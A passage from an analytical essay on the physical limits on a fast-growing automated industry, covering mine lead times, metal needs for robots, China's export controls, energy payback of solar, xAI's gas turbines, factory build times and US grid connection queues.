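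The most detailed objection came from a commenter whose company had spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining. Its machines could often run unattended for six hours or more, but workers still changed cutting tools once or twice a shift and spent up to an hour adjusting the machines afterwards. Sometimes they had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. The commenter estimated that a system able to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by top engineers, and that producing the circuit boards, chips, plastics and lubricants would take far more.

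Feynman replied that a pair of robot arms could do most of these jobs, and that once an AI had solved a problem, every Autofac could use the solution. The number of unsolved problems per machine would have to fall faster than the number of machines grew, and he admitted he only hoped it would. He also believes AI below human level would be enough. One commenter thinks the plan needs AI close to or above human level, and the account of the machining company supports that view.

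Another commenter asked why the machine should be so small, since a one-metre shed suits a rocket to the Moon, but on Earth a ship could deliver a much larger and more efficient seed. Feynman replied that a full-sized automated machine shop weighs 6,250 kg and copies itself in 25 weeks, so after two years one shop would become 16, weighing 100 tonnes. In the same time, one 50 kg Autofac would become about a million, weighing 50,000 tonnes. The comparison holds only if both can get everything they import on time. The Autofacs would need a million starter packs in those two years, half of them in the last five weeks.

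## Mining and refining

Feynman's sheds start with steel castings, and even an industry that made all its own parts would still need metal. It could buy refined metal, which takes weeks, or open a mine, which takes an average of about 16 years from discovery to first production. An industry that doubled every year would grow about 65,000-fold in that time. Binder nevertheless calculates that mining hardly slows an automated economy.

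### From a deposit to refined metal

Copper is a good example of how a metal is mined and refined. Geologists find a deposit and drill into it to measure how much metal it holds, and engineers study whether a mine would be profitable. The owner then gets permits and money, builds the mine and spends months or years bringing it up to full output. Copper ore now averages about 0.5% metal, so a mine digs about 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. A plant next to the mine crushes the ore and separates out a concentrate that is about 30% copper. A smelter turns the concentrate into impure copper, and a refinery purifies it with an electric current. Once all the plants are running, ore can become refined copper within weeks.

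In *Mine development times* (2024), Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan of S&P Global, a market data company, give the average time for each stage of development across 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023.

| Mines | Discovery, exploration and studies | Wait for a decision to build | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11.9 years | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper | 12.4 years | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
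| Nickel | 11.0 years | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| All 127 | 11.9 years | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

These times end when production starts, so they exclude the ramp-up to full output. The latest S&P Global figures, in *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo 2026), are 14 years for 203 operating mines and nearly 30 for 29 projects that have not opened yet. Manalo says the second figure is five times the lead time of the 1990s. Part of that rise comes from the sample, which covers deposits discovered since 1990, so any mine in it that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years.

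Estimates for the United States depend even more on which mines a study includes. The three American mines in the table's sample average 13 years. The average rises to almost 29 years when Bonakdarpour and colleagues add ten unopened projects and assume that those without a planned date start in 2030. The National Mining Association, an industry lobby, supported their study but supplied no data. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives an average of 19.1 years for the United States and 15.5 for the world.

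### Time for geology and time for permission

AI and robots could shorten exploration a great deal, with robots drilling many holes at once and AI redesigning the mine as each result came in. Studies of groundwater and wildlife would still take at least a year because they have to cover every season. Robot crews working day and night could also shorten construction, which takes about two years.

Manalo (2023) reports that permitting a mine can take seven to ten years in the United States, compared with around two in Canada and Australia. On US federal land, the environmental impact statement alone takes about four years. The Eagle nickel and copper mine in Michigan got its permit just over a year after its owner finished the studies, but it opened 12 years after the deposit was discovered.

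Governments can also withdraw permits. Ecuador revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold project in October 2025, four months after granting it, because farmers and Indigenous groups protested. In Arizona, prospectors discovered the Resolution copper deposit in 1995 on land that Native American tribes consider sacred. Manalo reports that a court allowed the necessary land transfer in March 2026, but state permits are still pending and the mine may not open until the mid-2030s.

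Trouble raising money has caused delays almost as long. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 12 years to go from finished studies to production, as it changed hands several times and its owners struggled to raise capital. Manalo (2024) describes similar trouble at Russia's Bystrinskoye copper mine, which opened seven years after its feasibility study. A very rich firm could avoid most of this wait by paying for the mine with its own money.

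If permits take up two of the 11.9 years before the studies end, AI that made the rest of that stage five times faster and halved construction time would cut the 15.7-year average to 6.6 years. If permits took eight years instead of two, the total would be 12.6 years. A builder that bought a deposit others had already explored and studied could open the mine in just over three years, given two years of permitting, no wait for lenders and fast construction.

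According to the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, known copper reserves would last 43 years at the present rate of mining, so the first few doublings wouldn't depend on new discoveries. But even three years to open a mine, most of it spent on permits, is three doublings for an industry that doubles yearly.

### Why poorer ore barely slows growth

Binder estimates the cost of depleting the best deposits. A mine whose ore is half as rich has to process twice as much of it, so he assumes the mine needs about twice the equipment per tonne of metal. Smelting costs stay the same because rich and poor ores yield the same concentrate.

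Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's buildings and equipment would therefore take roughly another 800 million tonnes, and the copper content of the marginal ore would fall from 0.5% to 0.37%. Mines would then need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. They would need twice as much for an economy five times as large, and 3.3 times as much for one ten times as large. At ten times, the figure is 4 for nickel and only 1.4 for iron and aluminium.

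Binder then increases the mines' equipment needs in his growth model, where the economy grows at 0.788 a year with equipment running round the clock.

| Equipment per tonne, compared with today | Growth if copper, nickel, lead and zinc cost more | Growth if iron, gold, silver and other ores cost more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.786 | 0.779 |
| 5 times | 0.780 | 0.752 |
| 10 times | 0.770 | 0.712 |
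| 20 times | 0.751 | 0.643 |

He considers a factor of two to three realistic for the copper group over the first several doublings, and about 1.5 for iron and other ores. Together these reduce growth by about 0.02 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by roughly eight days. The effect is small because mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment. Oil and gas are a larger problem, but solar or nuclear power could replace them.

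The multipliers only go up to a tenfold economy, and copper becomes much harder to extract soon after that. Below a concentration of about 0.1%, copper atoms are inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of in separate grains of ore, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder expects aluminium to replace copper in most electrical uses before that point. A private industry the size of American manufacturing would stay far from this limit.

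Binder's result is compatible with 16-year lead times because he counts equipment, and a mine waiting for a permit uses almost none. The wait delays the first tonne but adds very little to the equipment needed per tonne. Equipment standing idle during construction would not slow growth much either. If all of a mine's equipment stood unused for the full 2.3 years, the effect would be about the same as needing five times as much of it, which would cut growth by about 0.07, judging by Binder's figures for ores and other minerals.

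However, steady growth is possible only if builders started the mines early enough. If an industry doubles every year and mines take 2.3 years to build, builders must start about five times as much mining capacity today as they open today. If mines take 15.7 years, they must start about 50,000 times as much, which is impossible. Binder's rate applies to an economy in which lead times have already fallen to a few doublings at most. Until lead times fall that far, growth depends on existing mines and already mined metal.

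### Metal for a million robots

A humanoid robot weighs about 60 kg. ReHack, a technology website, quotes estimates from the consultancy CRU that each robot contains 17 to 25 kg of aluminium and 4 to 8 kg of copper. The table assumes 20 kg of aluminium, 6 kg of copper, 20 kg of steel and 3 kg of magnets, which take about 1.2 kg of rare-earth oxide to make. Batteries, plastics and electronics make up the rest. The world produces roughly 1.9 billion tonnes of steel, 70 million tonnes of aluminium, 23 million tonnes of copper and 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxide a year.

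| Material | In a million robots | Share of yearly world output | Robots a year that would take 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 20,000 tonnes | 0.001% | 950 million |
| Aluminium | 20,000 tonnes | 0.03% | 35 million |
| Copper | 6,000 tonnes | 0.03% | 38 million |
| Rare-earth oxide | 1,200 tonnes | 0.3% | 3 million |

Buying enough of the first three metals for a million robots would barely affect the market. Rare earths are the first to become a problem, and one of them, dysprosium, would run short sooner than the table suggests. If it makes up 3% of the magnets, a million robots would need 90 tonnes, probably a few percent of a year's supply. Miners can't increase dysprosium production alone, because rare earths occur together in fixed proportions. Each additional tonne would require mining and processing 50 to 100 tonnes of the mixture.

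Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* compares the robots' total weight, 600 million tonnes, with the combined yearly output of copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths, which is under 30 million tonnes. This exaggerates the difficulty, because most of a robot's weight is in more plentiful materials. On the assumptions above, the robots would need about 2.6 years of world copper output and about 31 years of world rare earth output.

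Robots are only a small part of a self-replicating industry. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, primary metals make up 6.7% of output and robots 1.4%. A million robots at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion and weigh 60,000 tonnes. An industry with those proportions would make about $140 billion of metal in the same year. If most of it were steel at around $1,000 a tonne, the steel would come to roughly 100 million tonnes, or 5% of world output.

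This estimate is crude, because dollar shares are a poor guide to weight and metal that one mill sells to another counts twice. But even if it is several times too high, an industry that makes a million robots a year along with their factories, machines and power lines would use far more metal than a company that assembles the same number of robots from bought parts. The industry would be among the largest metal users in the world, and after four or five more doublings it would need as much steel as the whole world makes now.

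### Refining and export controls

A few countries do most of the world's refining, and it is hard to build refineries elsewhere. Outside the leading producers, refineries cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*. Few firms there sell the equipment. Only one supplier outside China sells machines for an important step in making strong magnets, and they reportedly cost over ten times as much as Chinese ones. After the equipment arrives, engineers have to adjust the process until the product is pure enough for magnets or chips, which is often slow. AI might speed up the adjustments, but the buyer would still have to wait for the machines.

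China refines more than any other country for 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks, with an average share of about 70% (Electric Energy Online, 2026). For copper, though, the shortage is in mining. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025, and they compete so hard for concentrate that the benchmark fee they charge mining companies fell to zero in 2026. An industry with its own copper mine could therefore probably find a smelter. If it mined its own rare earths, it might not find a refinery, because the IEA expects that by 2035 countries other than China will be able to refine only about two-thirds of the rare earths they mine. Their planned magnet factories would be able to handle only a third.

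China has already used its position to restrict exports. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into chips and weapons. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and some carmakers outside China had to cut or stop production. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more, and on battery materials and equipment. The October rules would also have applied to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, so a robot maker couldn't have avoided them by buying its motors in a third country.

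China suspended the October rules the following month, after the two countries' presidents met. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is on hold until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Buyers still need licences, and exports to the American military or for military purposes remain illegal. The April 2025 rules remain in force, though China has begun to give some exporters general licences, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026). In May 2026, China restricted exports of sulphuric acid, which refiners use to process copper, lithium and rare earths.

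Price is a minor obstacle compared with China's export licensing. In spring 2026, dysprosium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, but tripling rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1%. A rich private buyer could easily pay more, but it could not make China grant a licence, and officials can ask applicants who the customer is and what the metal is for. A government faction may have more trouble getting a licence than a company if its order counts as military.

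### Ways round a new mine

The industry can buy refined metal while it is small. A workshop needs only a few tonnes, which any metal dealer can supply. A firm making a million robots from bought parts would have trouble only with rare earths. A fully closed industry of that size would need its own mines within a few doublings, and would have to apply for permits years before it needed the ore.

Scrap is quicker to exploit. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) lists two plants that use scrap and started production in 2025, a copper smelter in Georgia and a refinery in Kentucky. But most metal is still in use in buildings and machines. Recycling supplies only about 10% of the main energy minerals, and the IEA expects that share to reach close to 20% by 2040. A fast-growing industry gets very little scrap from its own equipment. If its machines last ten years and it doubles in size every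 year, it scraps about one machine for every thousand it builds.

Stockpiles suit materials that an industry needs in small amounts. The rare earths for a million robots would fill about 50 lorries. But a stock that would last ten years at today's rate of use would last only about three if use doubled every year. Governments are also building reserves. In early 2026 the United States announced Project Vault, a stockpile of rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals, which would give the officials who controlled it a source that a private firm lacks.

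Avoiding scarce elements in the design is a more lasting solution than stockpiling them. A robot with ferrite magnets or induction motors needs no dysprosium, so its maker needs no Chinese export licence. With either change, robot production could reach about 35 million a year, instead of three million, before it used 1% of the world's output of any metal. Aluminium would be the first to reach that share. Factories and power lines could similarly use aluminium instead of copper. Aluminium ore is plentiful, but smelting takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of metal, so an industry that switched would need more power instead of more copper mines.

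## Power without the grid

A 100-megawatt power plant running all year could smelt about 58,000 tonnes of aluminium, enough for nearly three million robots. But a self-replicating industry also needs energy to melt steel, run its machines and computers, and build the next power plant, so it can't keep doubling for long unless its power supply doubles too.

### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce the energy it took to build. In an example from the fourth part of Binder's series, a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, so it pays back in ten days. If E is the payback time and a group of panels puts all its output into making more panels, the group grows at

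g = 1/E

In the example, the panels could reproduce at a rate of 0.1 a day, doubling every seven days. The rest of the economy can't keep growing faster than this unless it uses less and less energy for each unit of output. An industry that buys its panels avoids this limit because the seller has already spent the energy to make them. A small private industry could therefore grow faster than its own panels could reproduce, for as long as outside factories kept supplying it.

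Binder calculates payback times from the 2017 input-output tables for an economy with no human workers or offices, whose factories run round the clock. With today's mix of fuels, this economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year and double in about seven months. If ordinary solar farms replaced the fossil fuels, the growth rate would fall to 0.48 and the doubling time would rise to about 17 months. Solar generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, which by itself limits growth to 0.64 a year. The iron and steel industry needs less than three weeks to make the steel for its own replacement.

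Fossil fuel allows faster growth because the energy is already in the ground, and the economy only has to build the wells, pipes and turbines. Binder objects that burning so much of it would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before reserves ran out. One private industry would be far below that scale in its first several doublings, so fossil fuel would probably be its quickest choice. Even free energy would raise growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit it.

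### Panels that last one year

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and most of their mass protects them through decades outdoors. Long-lived equipment is a poor investment in a fast-growing industry, so Binder designed a solar power system to last one year.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a micrometre thick. A square metre takes 4.08 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts at a sunny site, so it takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film. Cables and converters raise this to 1.7 days, and batteries for the night raise it to 4.3 days. Sending the power 1,000 km brings the total to 10.4 days,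 mostly because of the metal in the lines and towers.

The batteries would turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let the iron rust as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy, but the ore is almost free.

The factories that make all this take energy to build too, and fast growth spreads that energy over less output, just as it does the cost of a factory. In an industry growing at rate g, the average age of the equipment is only 1/g. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes about 2.6 terajoules to build and makes metal that embodies 62 terajoules a year, so it needs about 16 days to match its own energy cost. Binder estimated this for 36 processes. For the 1,000 km system, the payback time in days becomes

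E = 10.4 + 154g

Combining this with g = 1/E gives growth of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the time to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Binder tried versions with and without batteries, on site and 1,000 km away. The shortest doubling time in every version was between about ten days and a month, even if each shipment along the supply chain takes up to 12 days.

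Nobody makes this system at scale. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. Binder assumes 25% for whole panels under standard test conditions, which falls to about 20% outdoors. The battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, but tests have demonstrated lifetimes of only hundreds of hours. Claude helped with the design and sized the factories. Most of the factories recover their energy one to six times as fast as the comparable industry does today, but truck factories do so 19 times as fast.

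The payback estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one of these assumptions, because the energy is spread over many components. The larger uncertainty is about other industries. The design shows that energy need not limit growth, but Binder says that vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might limit it. If other industries kept their 2017 methods, his result for the case where energy is free suggests a doubling time of five or six months, however good the panels were.

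### What a private site can buy now

A workshop that uses a few hundred kilowatts can run on an ordinary grid connection. A large factory may wait years for one. Behind-the-meter power avoids that wait but has its own delays. The costs in the table are rough North American prices from 2025.

| | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery | Land per megawatt | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines and engines | $1,000–2,500 | Over five years for some large turbines, less for small units | About 0.1 acre | Constant supply by pipeline |
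| Solar with batteries, for steady power | $8,000–11,000 | Equipment is widely available | 65–90 acres | None |
| Small reactors | About $12,500 | Probably the 2030s | Under 1 acre, plus any safety zone | Specially enriched uranium |

The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* mentions an Oak Ridge report on the long wait for large turbines. An industry that doubled every year would be 32 times as large by the time a turbine with a five-year wait arrived. Even very large companies have to plan ahead. Chevron has agreed to supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts from an off-grid gas plant in Texas, but deliveries won't start until 2028, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*.

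Smaller plants are quicker to get but still need money up front. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a "financing wall" for developers of on-site power. A very rich firm could avoid this by paying for the plant itself. Fuel is harder to secure than financing. A 100-megawatt gas plant burns roughly 600,000 cubic metres of gas a day, far too much to stockpile for long, so whoever controls the pipeline can stop the factory.

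Solar power can't be shut off this way. Most panels and batteries come from China, and a Chinese export ban would stop a site from expanding, but its existing panels would keep working. Casey Handmer, who runs a solar fuels company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such a ban would hurt China more than the United States. Even if he is right, a private buyer would still be unable to expand.

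McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, quotes a December 2024 industry study that called off-grid solar probably faster than most or all alternatives for data centres. The study was about sites in the American Southwest, and neighbours can slow a project elsewhere. Mississippi's Hinds County approved a 396-megawatt solar farm in June 2024, but a resident who raised less than $4,000 for a legal challenge kept the case going until November 2026, when she lost (Rozier, 2026, *Hinds County solar farm can proceed, appeals court rules*). The farm would cover nearly 6,000 acres, or about 15 acres per megawatt of peak output. That includes wildlife corridors and a screen of trees, so a more tightly packed farm could use perhaps half as much land per megawatt.

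Small reactors are the slowest choice. In November 2026, US regulators issued a construction permit for four 80-megawatt reactors at Dow's chemical complex in Seadrift, Texas, according to National Law Review's *What We Are Reading*. The owners still have to build them and get permission to run them. The cost in the table comes from a different design, four 300-megawatt reactors that Ontario approved in 2025 for C$20.9 billion. A reactor's fuel is compact enough to store for years, but few plants make the kind the Texas reactors need.

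### A 100-megawatt factory on solar power

A factory that draws 100 megawatts day and night uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. If solar panels run it directly for ten hours, batteries must deliver 1,400 megawatt-hours over the other 14. If the batteries return 88% of what goes in, charging them takes about 1,590 megawatt-hours, so the panels must produce 1,000 + 1,590 = 2,590 megawatt-hours a day. At a sunny site, where panels average a quarter of their peak output, that takes about 430 megawatts of panels.

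If a short winter day brings 30% less sunlight and the panels can run the factory directly for only eight hours, the site needs about 620 megawatts of panels. The table uses the Hinds County figure for land, $1,200 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries.

| | Average day | Short winter day |
|---|---|---|
| Panels (peak output) | 430 MW | 620 MW |
| Batteries | 1,500 MWh | 1,700 MWh |
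| Land | 6,500 acres (26 km²) | 9,300 acres (38 km²) |
| Cost | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion |

Storing enough energy for one fully dark day would add about $0.5 billion. Gas engines able to carry the whole load would cost less than half as much, so most such sites would probably keep some engines.

The factory could instead run only while the sun shone. It would need about 170 megawatts of panels and no batteries, for roughly $200 million, but it would make only ten hours' worth of goods a day. At these prices, stopping at night gives more output per dollar only if the factory itself costs less than about $230 million. Some plants can't stop every night anyway. In an aluminium smelter, for example, the metal freezes if the power is off for more than a few hours.

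A gas plant for the same factory might cost $0.2 billion, which is $0.6 billion less than solar, and take up about ten acres. In an industry growing at 0.7 a year, the $0.6 billion saved would produce about $0.4 billion of extra equipment in the first year, while the fuel would cost about $25 million. A private industry in a hurry would therefore choose gas wherever it could get the turbines, the fuel and permission. Land also becomes a problem for solar as the industry grows. After five doublings, the factory would need about 840 km² of panels, more than the land area of New York City.

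### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented test of whether on-site power avoids delay is a data-centre project by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI started running Colossus, its first Memphis data centre, in June 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) reports that the site had 35 gas turbines without permits. Together they could produce up to 421 megawatts, according to *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*.

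The company applied for air permits about six months after the turbines started (Wittenberg, 2025, *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*). Officials said an exemption let turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. The law center's lawyers replied that no such exemption existed for turbines (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines, with a capacity of 247 megawatts. A county board upheld the permit six to one that December, the Tri-State Defender reported, and xAI removed the other 20 turbines.

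xAI had power for about a year before it had a permit. If it had applied on the day the data centre opened and waited the same six months or so, it would have had no turbines until about the end of 2024. Running the turbines before getting a permit gained it at least half a year, enough time for an industry that doubles yearly to grow by about 40%.

For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator wrote in July 2025 that it understood the machines to be mobile and temporary because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. According to the later lawsuit, xAI installed them between August and mid-December. At least 27 were on site by April 2026, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. Installing about half a gigawatt in under five months is far quicker than waiting for large new turbines.

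On 15 January, the federal Environmental Protection Agency restated that such turbines need permits, as Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports. In March, a Mississippi board approved 41 permanent turbines for the 114-acre site. xAI estimates that the turbines could emit over six million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

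The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce it. It asked the court to shut down the turbines that lacked permits and to fine xAI for every day of violation, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's law firms. xAI argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, and that such private lawsuits were unconstitutional. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, pointing out that the Pentagon relies on AI tools.

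Judge Debra Brown rejected both attempts in October. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports her 19 October ruling that the government can't end a private group's lawsuit on its own. On 30 October she found that the turbines were not mobile sources. She has not decided whether xAI must pay, or whether to shut the turbines down while the case continues. Setty (2026) reports in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that the government asked on 30 November to appeal the first ruling.

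By then the number of temporary turbines had reached 69. In July xAI agreed with the state to remove them all (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*, 2026), by July 2027 according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. In November the Mississippi board upheld its permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). xAI will therefore probably have permitted power before any court makes it turn off the temporary turbines.

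The penalties might not deter a rich firm. The maximum air-pollution fine is about €107,000 a day for each violation, according to TecnoAndroid, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to about €39 million. If the judge counted each of 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would exceed €1 billion, compared with the $20 billion xAI plans to invest in Southaven. The company also faces up to $6.1 million in penalties for allegedly starting construction there without water permits, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

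Few other builders could count on the treatment xAI received. Mississippi accepted the trailer argument, and after Brown's ruling the regulator said her order did not bind it. The Justice Department also sided with xAI. A firm without that support might have had to switch off its generators within months, and a state that wanted to stop the firm could have refused the exemption at the start.

On-site power also left xAI dependent on turbine makers. According to Floodlight, Mississippi exempts trailer turbines from permits only for their first year. The permanent plant was still under construction more than a year after xAI installed its first trailer turbines. SpaceX has begun making its own turbine blades to speed up generator production, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. xAI has also installed eight converted aircraft engines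 of up to 50 megawatts each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*.

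## Permits, grid connections and construction time

On-site power can let a factory open without waiting for a grid connection, but its owner still needs land, permits, a building and machines. The owner first has to find a site where zoning rules allow heavy industry. Regulators then review expected emissions, waste water and harm to wildlife before issuing environmental and air permits. If the factory will use the grid, a utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra load and builds whatever is missing. Contractors put up the building and suppliers deliver the machines. Finally, engineers commission the plant, which means running it and correcting faults until it makes good products at full speed.

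Some of these steps can overlap. For example, an owner can order machines before it has a permit if it accepts that it may never get to use them at the planned site.

Electrical equipment can take longer to arrive than the factory takes to build. The National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* cites a 2025 survey that put the average American wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years. Making a transformer takes only about three months, and most of the rest is a queue of earlier orders, so more transformer factories would shorten the wait. T&D World's *Grid Planning Gaps Reveal Bottlenecks That Transmission Planners Must Address* reports that large customers hope to connect within months or a few years, but planning, permitting and building a new transmission line usually takes five to ten years or more.

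### How long five plants took

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if there were no limit on spending. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and two years or more is usual in most Western countries. Construction times vary widely between plants.

| Plant | From announcement to start of work | From start of work to production |
|---|---|---|
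| Tesla car plant, Shanghai | About 6 months | 8 months to trial cars, 12 to regular production |
| Tesla battery plant, Shanghai | About 13 months | 9 months |
| Tesla car plant, Grünheide, Germany | About 3 months | About 25 months |
| TSMC chip plant, Arizona | About 11 months | About 3½ years |
| Ford car plant, Louisville, converted to electric vehicles | Existing site | 8 to 10 months |

The well-known figure of 168 days for building Tesla's Shanghai car plant counts working days from permits to a finished plant, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. At five working days a week, that is nearly eight months. Tesla delivered the first 15 cars on 30 December 2019, almost a year after breaking ground (Bloomberg, 2019).

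Tesla got its approvals quickly because the city wanted the factory. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2019) describes a special city task force that tried to cut the approval period from the typical 15 months to five. When the building was ready, the authorities issued an acceptance certificate within three days of Tesla's application, according to Electrek. If approvals took five months and physical work took twelve, approvals would make up a little under a third of the total time, compared with more than half if they took the typical 15 months.

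Commissioning can take a small share of the time needed to bring a factory into operation. Construction of Tesla's Shanghai battery plant took seven months, according to the Lin-gang Special Area (2024). Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) reports nine months from groundbreaking to operation, which leaves about two for commissioning.

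Tesla built its factory in Grünheide, near Berlin, while waiting for the final permit. It started clearing the site in February 2020 under provisional approvals, which required it to restore the land if the final permit never came. A court stopped the tree-felling for a few days that month. Tesla had hoped to start production in July 2021, but the state of Brandenburg granted the final permit only in March 2022, and Tesla delivered its first cars less than three weeks later. It had already been making test cars, so by the end the lack of a permit was holding up the plant. Tesla caused some of the delay by adding a battery plant to its application, which meant the public consultation had to start again.

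Physical work took most of the time at TSMC's Arizona factory. In 2023 the company postponed production because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and volume production began in late 2024. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, has also blamed permits and local building rules, and says construction took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

Ford needed little permission in Louisville because it already had the site, the building and the power line. Buying and converting an old plant is probably the quickest way for a Western builder to start. But few plants are for sale at any time, and an industry that doubled every year would soon have to build new ones.

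### The American grid in late 2026

Two queues matter to a new factory, and one of them is for power plants waiting to connect to the grid. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's count of about 8,200 generation and storage projects in this queue, with a combined capacity of 2,061 gigawatts. Developers have built only 13% of the capacity that joined the queue between 2000 and 2020.

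Large electricity customers wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. In Texas, they have requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres account for about 90% of it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). At Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, data centres have requested 293 gigawatts and industry only 19. A robot factory would compete with data centres for the same lines and substations.

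Much of this demand will never appear. Berkeley energy economist Severin Borenstein told a conference that developers file duplicate requests with several utilities and build wherever power becomes available first (Broadband Breakfast, *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated*, 2026). He still thinks near-term demand exceeds what utilities can meet with the equipment available.

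The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, sorted its connection requests in September. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT left 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, out of its first group study and conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier. The top tier alone equals almost three-quarters of the state's record demand, though some of those projects already have power.

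PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers 13 states. It has no queue for large customers and relies on forecasts from their utilities (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). In November PJM asked federal regulators to let it study new power plants and large customers together, which would cut the study from two years to 12 months (The Business Times, *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*). A data-centre trade group fears the change will lengthen delays. PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026), so a factory using the new process would get its answer in late 2028 at the earliest.

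PJM was responding to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. In June, FERC ordered six regional operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. The original deadline was 60 days, with a possible extension of up to 90 (Mondaq, *FERC Issues Pivotal Show Cause Orders To Grid Operators*, 2026). In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 megawatts at one site, which would include a 100-megawatt robot factory. In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, partly because cutting off large customers that brought no new generation would intrude on the states' powers (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

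Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the six grid operators' proposals. Several would connect customers sooner if they agreed to switch off on request. PJM would require these customers to cut their power use within five minutes, suspending service for 120 days after the first failure and ending it after the second. Robots and machine tools could probably stop that quickly, and so could a smelter if the interruption was short. New England's operator would require customers who want uninterrupted service to bring a new power supply. PJM would also limit the on-site generation a customer could subtract from its grid demand to 50 megawatts, with some exemptions, so a large factory that kept a grid connection would gain less from its own turbines.

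### The Texas pause

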